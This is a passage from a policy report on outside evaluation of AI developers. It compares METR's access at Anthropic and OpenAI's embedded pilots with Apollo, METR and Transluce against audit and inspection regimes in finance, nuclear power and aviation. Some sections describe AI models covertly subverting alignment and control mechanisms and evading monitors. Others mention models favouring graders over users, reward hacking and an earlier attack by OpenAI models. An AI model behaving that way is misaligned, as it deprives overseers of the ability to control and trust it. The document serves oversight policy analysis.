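The Anthropic exercise also contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies, published in May. METR described the exercise as the most unusual part of the work, so the depth of access probably varied among the companies. The report covered February and March, before OpenAI began training the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face, so no level of access could have revealed problems in those models.

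### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. The team has company hardware and a place to work. It can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require some redactions.

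Using company hardware should also reduce how much confidential material METR holds on its own systems, which attackers have already targeted. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive.

METR raises its own money, including commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. AI companies such as Anthropic give it model access and tokens.

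METR published two results of its work at Anthropic on 5 November. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. The second judgement is less favourable to Anthropic, which is some evidence that working inside the company has not made METR uncritical.

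The other publication assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the publication raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check how well the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

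Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### OpenAI's four pilots

In September, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

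The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI promised access to checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, documentation, and the researchers and engineers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs.

Apollo's pilot is the largest with a published size, at six people for four months. It concerns subversion, in which a model covertly undermines the mechanisms its developers use to align or control it. Apollo is to assess four claims:

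1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong evaluations and simulated attacks do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

This design follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. The design partly answers Cotra's objection that companies' statements are too vague to disprove, because one recorded attempt at subversion would refute the third claim.

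METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access, so the assessment could miss problems that arise in other runs. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

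Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the work starts in early December and lasts six weeks. That is longer than the 20 business days in the EU code, although the six weeks include Christmas and New Year. Transluce can see the raw written reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that is for internal use only. It cannot publish results about internal-only models. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

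Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will use its own software to help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The newsletter also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

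Because Goodfire's role is closer to that of a supplier, the table compares only the other four agreements.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six | Two in the earlier monitor test, one of them from Redwood Research | Number not announced; OpenAI approves each person |
| Length | Began in October; Anthropic pledged "ongoing" access | Four months | Three weeks for the earlier test; the new work covers one training run | Six weeks |
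| Models and checkpoints | Internal tools and systems, nearly as for the company's risk team | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints | Relevant checkpoints from the run | A handful of models, with raw reasoning |
| Data and records | Private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data | Relevant training data, test results, records of interventions in training, flagged behaviour | Samples of training and test transcripts; monitoring records | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
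| Staff interviews | Evaluators have a workspace at the company | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | OpenAI's general promise of discussions with staff | No specific term announced |
| Who sets the scope | Anthropic's pledge names safety commitments, incidents and training | Four agreed claims; the two sides dispute the access | METR, within the agreed run and access | Agreed in advance; OpenAI decides on extra access |
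| Who pays | METR raises its own funds; Anthropic supplies hardware and workspace | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | METR raises its own funds; OpenAI has supplied tokens | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Disputes | METR can disclose whether redactions affected its findings | OpenAI's procedure for embedded assessors; Apollo can explain limits publicly | OpenAI's procedure for embedded assessors | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |

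The board committee in the last entry is the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company independently. If the usual route fails, Transluce can go directly to the committee, bypassing the managers whose work it is assessing. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, so someone with authority over OpenAI should see whatever the public version omits.

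### Google, Microsoft and other companies

Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments, and Google DeepMind also took part in the secure enclave tests described earlier. Google's and Meta's contributions to the *Frontier Risk Report* came months before the September pledges, so they are not evidence that those pledges have been kept.

METR does not list Microsoft or Elon Musk's AI company as partners in these pilots, although the AI Evaluator Forum welcomed calls for outside evaluation from leaders including Satya Nadella and Musk. Either company may have made arrangements with other evaluators.

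### Comparison with employee-like access

An employee who assesses risks can usually open the relevant systems without asking permission each time, read colleagues' messages and question engineers informally. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to this. Transluce says its access at OpenAI "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

Conversations with staff are a large part of the difference. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without OpenAI's pre-approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under this rule, an engineer could not discreetly report a problem to Apollo. Such rules can keep useful information from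 evaluators. In METR's investigation of the July attack, it was in interviews that researchers mentioned the earlier message boards.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

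The field has no settled standard, as OpenAI says, but the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter had already proposed giving evaluators the same access as senior staff who assess risks, and Sam Altman had pledged "employee-like access". A limited pilot is a reasonable way to find problems before opening more systems, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge, which its announcement did not mention.

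The assessments also cover less than an employee can see. OpenAI's first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, including how it responds to worrying behaviour. An assessment of models, tests and monitors would probably not examine such responses. METR's investigation of the July attack was also unable to examine them.

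### The White House Accord

OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, released on 29 September, developers should watch for risks, set up internal controls and have outside "auditors or evaluators" check that the controls work. Internal teams should then deal with the risks they identify, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the findings and the response.

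In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) writes that the accord does not define who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gaps are real. Two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the major risks.

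If Goodfire's researchers help OpenAI debug a training run, they should not later decide whether that run was safe. OpenAI has other assessors for that, but because the definitions are missing, a company with only one outside partner could count the same kind of help as independent evaluation.

The phrase "auditors or evaluators" is also open to interpretation. An evaluator may test a model thoroughly without checking whether managers followed the safety policy, which an auditor of the whole company would need to know. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilots plausibly satisfy the accord. The accord leaves so much undefined that six weeks of access to a handful of models could satisfy it, as could METR's much deeper access at Anthropic.

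### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

By 4 December, less than three weeks after the pilots were announced, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what Apollo could examine. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also said OpenAI was disappointed at what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision during the discussions. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both statements and reports that the talks were continuing as of 5 December.

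Both statements could be accurate. Chen was talking about initial access, and OpenAI had promised only "selected" models and "relevant" data for the first stage, so it may have planned to start small and add more. But in the announcement OpenAI also referred to multiple models and checkpoints, monitoring systems, and the behaviour those systems had flagged, which one part of one model's training would hardly cover. Chen, as quoted, did not say how much more access OpenAI planned to give.

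Nightingale agreed with Apollo, writing in a memo quoted by Faisal that the access was too little to assess Apollo's four claims. It was also less than OpenAI had announced, the memo said, which was already less than Altman had promised. Asked about Meinke's comments, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety, but she did not address the scope of the access.

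Apollo said from the start that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It did secure the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. Since OpenAI controls the access, publicity may be Apollo's strongest means of getting more.

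If Meinke's description is correct, Apollo could test its first claim for only a fraction of one model's training, and a good result there might not hold for the rest. Apollo and OpenAI found earlier that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for. The second claim requires results from strong tests on more than one model, and the third requires records of internal use, which training data cannot replace. Apollo could make some progress on the fourth by checking whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning during that part of training, but the model may reason differently once staff are using it. Unless OpenAI widens access, Apollo will have to report most of what it set out to assess as untested.

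## How financial auditing secures full access

Apollo can protest in public if OpenAI withholds records, but no law obliges OpenAI to answer Apollo's questions or obtain its opinion. Financial auditors have more leverage. In the UK, they have a legal right to a company's records, and people who mislead them can go to prison. In the US, a listed company must file an auditor's opinion with its accounts, so an auditor who cannot get the evidence can withhold an opinion the company needs.

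### The right to records and answers in the UK

*Companies Act 2006, Section 499* (2006) lets an auditor inspect a company's financial records "at all times", including vouchers, the documents that support entries in the books. The auditor can also demand any information or explanation "he thinks necessary" for the audit, so the auditor decides what is necessary. By contrast, in OpenAI's pilot with Transluce, OpenAI decides whether to grant extra access.

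The duty to answer applies to every officer and employee, to anyone else who holds the company's books, and to the company's UK subsidiaries and their staff and auditors. It also applies to people who held one of these positions at the relevant time, so an employee cannot avoid it by resigning. The government's explanatory notes, *Sections 498 to 502* (2006), add that the auditor can make the company obtain information from overseas subsidiaries. An auditor who cannot get all the necessary information must report that too.

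Section 499 exempts material protected by legal privilege, such as confidential advice from a lawyer. It has no exemption for trade secrets.

A separate section, *Auditor's rights to information*, sets out the penalties. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives an auditor false or misleading information on a material point faces up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. Because recklessness is enough, an employee who assures the auditor that a list is complete without checking it risks prosecution. Failing to answer without delay is also an offence unless answering was not reasonably practicable, but it is punishable only by a fine. The auditor can also ask a court for an order to enforce the right to information.

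Prosecutors have made little use of these powers. *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, an opinion piece from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), complains that there have been no successful prosecutions, even after major scandals. It contrasts the two-year maximum sentence with seven years for shoplifting goods worth more than £200. It also calls the limit on using people's answers as evidence in criminal cases a "get out of jail free" card, which is an overstatement because prosecutors can use the answers to prove that someone misled the auditor. The limit mainly helps a person who tells the auditor the truth about some other offence. The lack of successful prosecutions is a better criticism, although it does not show how many people answer honestly because the offence exists.

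### Executives' duties in the United States

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* includes two sections of the Act that affect what auditors learn. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out no material fact needed to keep it from being misleading.

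They must also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about every significant weakness in the company's financial controls, and about any fraud, however small, that involves managers or staff with an important role in those controls. Auditors therefore do not have to guess what to ask for, unlike the auditor in the earlier example, who did not know that 50 test runs were missing.

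Executives can certify only what they know, so Anthropic's executives could honestly have signed such a statement during the eleven months when nobody noticed the gap in the company's biological-weapons filters. Section 302 partly addresses this problem by making the signing officers responsible for controls that bring important information to them and requiring them to evaluate those controls within the 90 days before the report.

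Section 303 bans officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from misleading or coercing an auditor to make the accounts misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, turned this ban into a detailed rule in *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003). The rule covers failed attempts, as well as people who did not intend to deceive but should have known that their action could make the accounts materially misleading.

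The SEC's examples include offering the auditor a future job, threatening to cancel a contract because the auditor objects to the accounting, and trying to have a particular partner removed. Handing over information late or putting the auditor under undue time pressure can also qualify. The rule also covers a customer or supplier who sends the auditor a false confirmation at an executive's direction.

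The SEC accepted that companies often have legitimate reasons to replace an auditor, so cancelling a contract does not by itself break the rule. If an AI company declined to invite a critical evaluator back, its motive would be similarly unclear. But under a similar rule, an evaluator who had an email linking the decision to an unwelcome finding could take that email to a regulator.

### Promises from managers and evidence from outsiders

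The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created, sets standards for audits of US-listed companies and inspects the firms that do them. Its standards require auditors to obtain a letter in which managers confirm, among other things, that they have made all financial records and related data available. According to the PCAOB's *AI 28*, an interpretation of its standards on tax ("AI" stands for "auditing interpretation"), managers cannot leave records out of that statement on the grounds that they are too small to matter.

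The letter works much like the attestations that OpenAI gave METR, except that refusing to sign has a set consequence. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment*, a refusal rules out a clean opinion and is ordinarily enough for the auditor to give no opinion or to resign. It should also make the auditor doubt the managers' other statements. The auditor must still check the claims in a signed letter, because the PCAOB treats such letters as evidence but not as a substitute for audit procedures.

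Some companies have also let financial auditors read their tax files but asked them not to keep copies or write their own summaries. These files may include an analysis of which of the company's tax positions are weakest, and the companies feared that the tax authority would obtain it from the auditor. The PCAOB requires the auditor's records to contain enough of the analysis, copied or summarised, to support the auditor's conclusion. The auditor cannot rely solely on an opinion from the company's lawyers. A redacted opinion from an outside tax adviser may be acceptable only if enough remains for the auditor to understand the company's position and reach an independent conclusion.

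Auditors can obtain some evidence without going through the company. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which covers financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, requires auditors to obtain evidence directly from an outside source for cash held by a bank or other third party. The auditor usually asks the bank in writing to confirm the balance. The auditor chooses the accounts, sends the request and receives the reply, so that nobody at the company can alter the exchange.

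A form that asks the bank to fill in the balance may give better evidence than one that asks it to confirm the company's figure, because a busy clerk could simply agree. An answer given only by telephone does not count as a response. A reply from an address other than the one the auditor wrote to may mean that someone intercepted the request.

### A missing bank balance

Suppose a US-listed company reports net assets of $300 million, including $80 million in an account at a foreign bank. The auditor asks the bank to confirm the balance and gets no reply, even after a reminder. The finance director then emails a bank statement and a letter from a trustee who manages the account. The auditor cannot rely on these because both came through the company and someone could have forged them. The auditor asks to view the account on the bank's secure website, but the company refuses.

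The auditor has not shown that the money is missing. If it is, net assets are $220 million, about 27% less than reported. Other figures would also be in doubt, including the sales recorded as the source of the cash. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, a gap in the evidence is more significant when it affects more of the accounts. The standard also says that an auditor should ordinarily give no opinion when the company has significantly restricted the audit.

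| What happens | What the auditor knows | Likely opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The bank confirms $80 million | The balance is supported | Unqualified, if the rest of the audit is sound |
| The bank does not reply, but the auditor sees the balance on its website | The balance is supported by other evidence | Unqualified, if the rest of the audit is sound |
| A fire destroyed the only records of a separate $15 million investment | One figure may be wrong, with little effect on others | Qualified: the accounts are fair "except for" the possible effects |
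| The company blocks every check on the $80 million | Too little to judge the accounts | Disclaimer: no opinion |
| The bank has no such account, and the company will not correct its figures | The accounts are seriously wrong | Adverse: the accounts are not fair |

The auditor can give a disclaimer without proving fraud or error. The burden of proof falls on the company, as in the stricter kind of AI audit that Cen and Alur describe.

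The PCAOB is also strict about wording. In the case of the fire, an auditor who writes that the accounts are fair "except for" something must name the possible effects on the accounts, rather than the limitation on the audit, so that readers learn which figures might be wrong. The PCAOB considers phrases such as "subject to" not forceful enough. Without any new law, AI evaluators could likewise state which of their conclusions might have changed if they had seen the records a company withheld. This would be more useful to readers than a list of those records.

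For a US-listed company, the third and fourth rows lead to much the same result. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a disclaimer does not satisfy the filing rules, and if an auditor qualifies an opinion because the audit's scope was limited, SEC staff treat the required audit as not performed. The SEC may waive this in rare cases. Otherwise it considers the annual report late, and the company may no longer be allowed to use a short form for selling new securities. Refusing access is therefore usually worse for a company than granting it, unless the auditor would find something even more damaging.

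### How the PCAOB obtained work papers from China

PCAOB inspectors read an audit firm's work papers to judge whether the evidence supported the firm's opinion. In mainland China and Hong Kong, local firms could examine their clients' records, but Chinese authorities prevented the PCAOB from fully checking the firms' work. The authorities cited national sovereignty and the risk that work papers contained state secrets. The firms' clients could still sell shares to US investors.

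Years of negotiation, including agreements in the 2010s, did not resolve the dispute. Pressure for a tougher approach grew in 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that staff had fabricated sales worth about $300 million. That December, the US enacted the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. According to the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, the PCAOB must determine whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. If so, the SEC must require companies that use those firms to make extra disclosures, and must ban trading in their securities if the obstruction continues for a set period, originally three consecutive years.

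The PCAOB made its first such finding on China and Hong Kong in December 2021. It named 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*, and the SEC then identified more than 170 companies that used those firms. The threat affected businesses that wanted American capital, which gave the Chinese government a reason to compromise.

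On 26 August 2022, the two sides signed an agreement that the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) calls only a first step. The PCAOB set three criteria for complete access:

1. It alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
2. Its inspectors see complete work papers, with nothing removed, and can keep information as needed.
3. It can directly interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

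The US and Chinese governments described the terms of their agreement differently. According to Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022), Chinese regulators said the work papers would pass through them and they would take part in interviews. The law firm Davis Polk noted that neither side published the agreement, so outsiders could not check the terms themselves. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said inspectors would see some items, such as personal details, without taking copies.

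The PCAOB therefore tested the agreement before accepting it. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, examining audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. On 15 December 2022, it announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its earlier finding. Later that month, Congress shortened the period of refused access that triggers a trading ban from three years to two.

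Access took "more than 15 years and an act of Congress", according to CCH's *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022). The agreement came only 20 months after the law, which strongly suggests that the threat of delisting led to it. The PCAOB also credits the law.

The PCAOB published the first reports from these inspections in May 2023, having found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it examined. That November, it fined three firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. In July 2025, it revoked the registration of the Hong Kong firm Centurion ZD over its audit work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). The PCAOB's report on KPMG's Hong Kong firm is dated 29 January 2026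 (PCAOB 2026), so the access was still producing results more than three years after the agreement. The access remains conditional because, according to CCH, the PCAOB decides every year whether it can still inspect completely, and a new refusal would restart the process that leads to a trading ban.

The PCAOB could read complete work papers and publish its findings without publishing the papers themselves. It is harder for a government to refuse this on grounds of secrecy than to refuse full publication.

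### Enron, Wirecard and access that auditors did not use

Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had staff working permanently in Enron's headquarters and knew about many of the partnerships. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed the risks of keeping Enron as a client and decided to keep it. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

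Lack of access explains part of Andersen's failure at Enron. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had concealed an agreement that would have changed the accounting for one partnership. But Andersen had seen enough elsewhere to object and often did not. Its staff later shredded Enron documents. The case is a warning especially for embedded AI evaluators, because working in Enron's offices and knowing its staff for years did not make Andersen more willing to challenge its client.

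Wirecard, a German payments company, is a clearer example of the two problems. It claimed to hold €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets, in accounts that a trustee managed in Asia. Its auditor, EY, gave clean opinions for years. EY could have written to a Singapore bank about accounts that supposedly held up to €1 billion, but the *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that for three years EY had relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard instead of asking the bank directly.

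KPMG, which Wirecard's supervisory board had hired for a special investigation, reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the company's business with outside partners, partly because those partners had not cooperated. In June, two banks in the Philippines told EY that documents that supposedly showed Wirecard's money were fake. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. The checks that exposed the fraud were ordinary and would have worked years earlier.

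Routine inspections suggest that auditors quite often fail to gather enough evidence. PCAOB staff found that the auditor had not obtained enough evidence for its opinion in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. An auditor can reach the right conclusion without enough evidence, so these figures do not show how many companies' accounts were wrong. They also probably overstate the rate for all audits, because the PCAOB selects many of the audits it reviews for their risk.

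Some auditors barely do the work. In May 2024, the SEC permanently suspended BF Borgers, then one of the busiest auditors of US-listed companies, alleging "deliberate and systemic failures" in work that appeared in more than 1,500 filings. Stronger access rights would not have helped, because the firm was not using those it had. Someone also needs to inspect the auditors, and can do so only if they keep work papers. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of US-listed companies, so outsiders usually cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a careless one with the same conclusion.

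### What carries over to AI

Several of these mechanisms do not depend on accounting rules. A law could let auditors of AI companies decide which records they need and could require executives to tell them about known failures. Auditors could also seek confirmation from outside the company. In the earlier monitoring example, a cloud provider could tell the auditor directly how much computing the company had bought, which might reveal the 12 deployments missing from the list. Contractors could confirm which models they had used. Outside confirmation would be harder to get for a company that runs its own data centres, as Google does, because the company holds the computing records as well as the deployment list.

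The threat of a disclaimer is harder to copy. It works because companies need audited accounts to raise money from the public, and because a regulator rejects accounts without a proper opinion. The White House accord attaches no such consequence to an evaluator's refusal to give an opinion. An AI company could publish the refusal, or say nothing about it, and release its model anyway. Under a similar rule for AI, something the company wants, such as permission to release a model, would have to depend on an opinion based on evidence without serious gaps.

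AI also has no settled equivalent of accounting rules for deciding whether a model is safe. A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether accounts are fair under published principles that the company, its investors and the regulator all recognise. An Illinois AI law refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but those standards cover how to gather evidence and do not define safety.

Without that definition, auditors also struggle to decide how serious a gap is. In finance, a matter is material if it could affect the judgement of someone relying on the accounts. AS 3105 tells auditors to consider the matter's size, its importance to the company and how many other figures it affects. In the monitoring example, the missing deployments were 3% of the total but produced 20% of outputs. An AI auditor has no accepted rule for deciding which figure matters more, or whether either justifies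 a disclaimer.

Auditors can avoid part of this problem by assessing specific claims. For example, "Our monitors receive at least 95% of outputs from internal deployments" includes a threshold, so the claim is false if the monitors receive only 80%. Apollo's four claims about subversion are partly specific, though phrases such as "strong evaluations" would need definitions. An auditor could give a separate opinion on each claim, and disclaim an opinion on those that lack evidence, instead of issuing one verdict on whether the company is safe.

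Under the PCAOB's AS 3105, if a company asks an auditor to report only on its balance sheet and provides everything needed for that, the assignment is limited but has no scope limitation. METR's new work at OpenAI could fit this description because it covers a single training run. Its report could be sound for that run if METR gets all the evidence it needs. Apollo, by contrast, set out to assess four broad claims, so by the standards of financial auditing it should disclaim an opinion on any that OpenAI's restrictions keep it from testing properly.

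## Inspection and disclosure in nuclear power, aviation and medicines

Inspectors of reactors, aircraft and medicines do work closer to an AI auditor's than financial auditors do, because they judge whether something is dangerous rather than whether a company's figures are fair. The companies they inspect also have secrets to protect.

| Mechanism | What triggers access | Who sees the unredacted material | What refusal costs |
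|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | Nothing in particular; they work at the plant | The inspectors | Fines or loss of the operating licence |
| Managed access for international nuclear inspectors | A spot check, or a question about what a state has declared | The state; inspectors see enough to answer their question | Diplomatic pressure and, at worst, referral to the UN Security Council |
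| Delegated certification of US aircraft | The manufacturer's application | The manufacturer's own staff; the regulator sees what they pass on | No approval, or prosecution for deceit |
| US inspection of drug factories | A routine visit, a suspicion or an application | The regulator's inspectors | The factory's products become illegal to sell |
| European publication of clinical reports | A decision on an application to sell a medicine | The regulator | The regulator can reject a redaction and publish the text |

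### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at commercial nuclear power plants. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the plant's owner, under 10 CFR 50.70, to give them a rent-free office with full access to the plant. The office must also have visual and acoustic privacy, so managers cannot easily see or hear who comes in to talk.

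Plants must give inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once the inspectors have identified themselves and followed the plant's security and radiation procedures, according to the text of the rule on FindLaw. The agency emphasised the comparison with employees because commenters on an earlier version suggested it, according to an NRC paper on the drafting of the rule. The rule also forbids plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

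The AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposes this standard for embedded evaluators, and much of the rule could apply to AI companies almost word for word. The ban on warnings would be especially useful because it could stop a company's security team from telling managers which files an evaluator had opened.

The inspectors' position is harder to copy. They work for the government, so a plant cannot choose them or decline to invite them back after a critical report. The NRC also normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant, to keep them from growing too close to the staff. METR's team at Anthropic has similar access, but by agreement with the company. An AI model can also run in several data centres at once, so an evaluator needs accounts on the company's systems more than a desk in its headquarters.

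Inspectors stationed at a plant can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked at the site. In 2006, the operator admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition and the operator's own inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million. The resident inspectors had full access and could have found the corrosion, but they also relied on what the staff told them.

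### Managed access under the Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Until the 1990s, its inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspection teams in Iraq uncovered a large secret weapons programme that annual inspections of declared sites had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The inspectors had the same problem as the auditor in the earlier example, whose list of 400 deployments was missing 12.

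The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, extends inspections well beyond declared nuclear material. According to an IAEA leaflet, inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 2 or 24 hours' notice, and can visit other locations to collect environmental samples. Countries choose whether to join, but the protocol is legally binding once in force. It was in force in 141 states by March 2023.

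Wider access meant inspectors would see more secrets, including some that could help another country build a bomb. Article 7 of the protocol therefore provides for managed access. The same provision appears in the version that 13 European countries signed, the IAEA's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998). A state can ask for special arrangements to protect information that would help weapons spread, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. For example, the state might cover equipment or switch off a screen. But the arrangements must not prevent inspectors from providing credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

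The protocol thus limits secrecy according to what the inspector needs to find out, which is a better test for AI than whether a record is sensitive. Suppose an AI company fears that its computing records would reveal the size of an unreleased model. It could hide the project names, prices and number of chips, but not the codes that let the auditor match each entry to the list of monitored deployments, because without them the auditor could not tell whether any were missing. If the codes themselves revealed sensitive information, the company would have to find another way to make the match, perhaps by replacing them with new codes in both records while the auditor watched.

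The comparison is weaker for evidence that someone has tried to remove. Handling uranium leaves particles that are hard to clean away, and inspectors can find them by wiping surfaces and sending the samples to a laboratory. A company can delete a log without leaving such residue, so AI auditors would have to rely more on outside records, such as a cloud provider's bills.

The protocol also depends on governments' continued cooperation. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA could not compel access. The agency can report a country to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto action. An AI company that agreed to managed access under a voluntary contract could withdraw even more easily.

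### What Boeing withheld about the 737 MAX

Aviation is a cautionary example of giving a regulator's work to company employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification of their companies' designs. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that 47 FAA staff oversaw 1,500 Boeing employees who did most of this work, or about 32 employees for each FAA staff member.

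These employees had better access than most auditors could expect, but Boeing paid them. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) reports that some engineers worked on a design and then approved it on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which Democratic staff published in 2020 after an 18-month investigation.

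The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in a sharp, high-speed turn. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), in which Boeing admitted the facts, the company told the FAA in June 2015 that MCAS could switch on only in such a turn, which airline pilots would not normally make.

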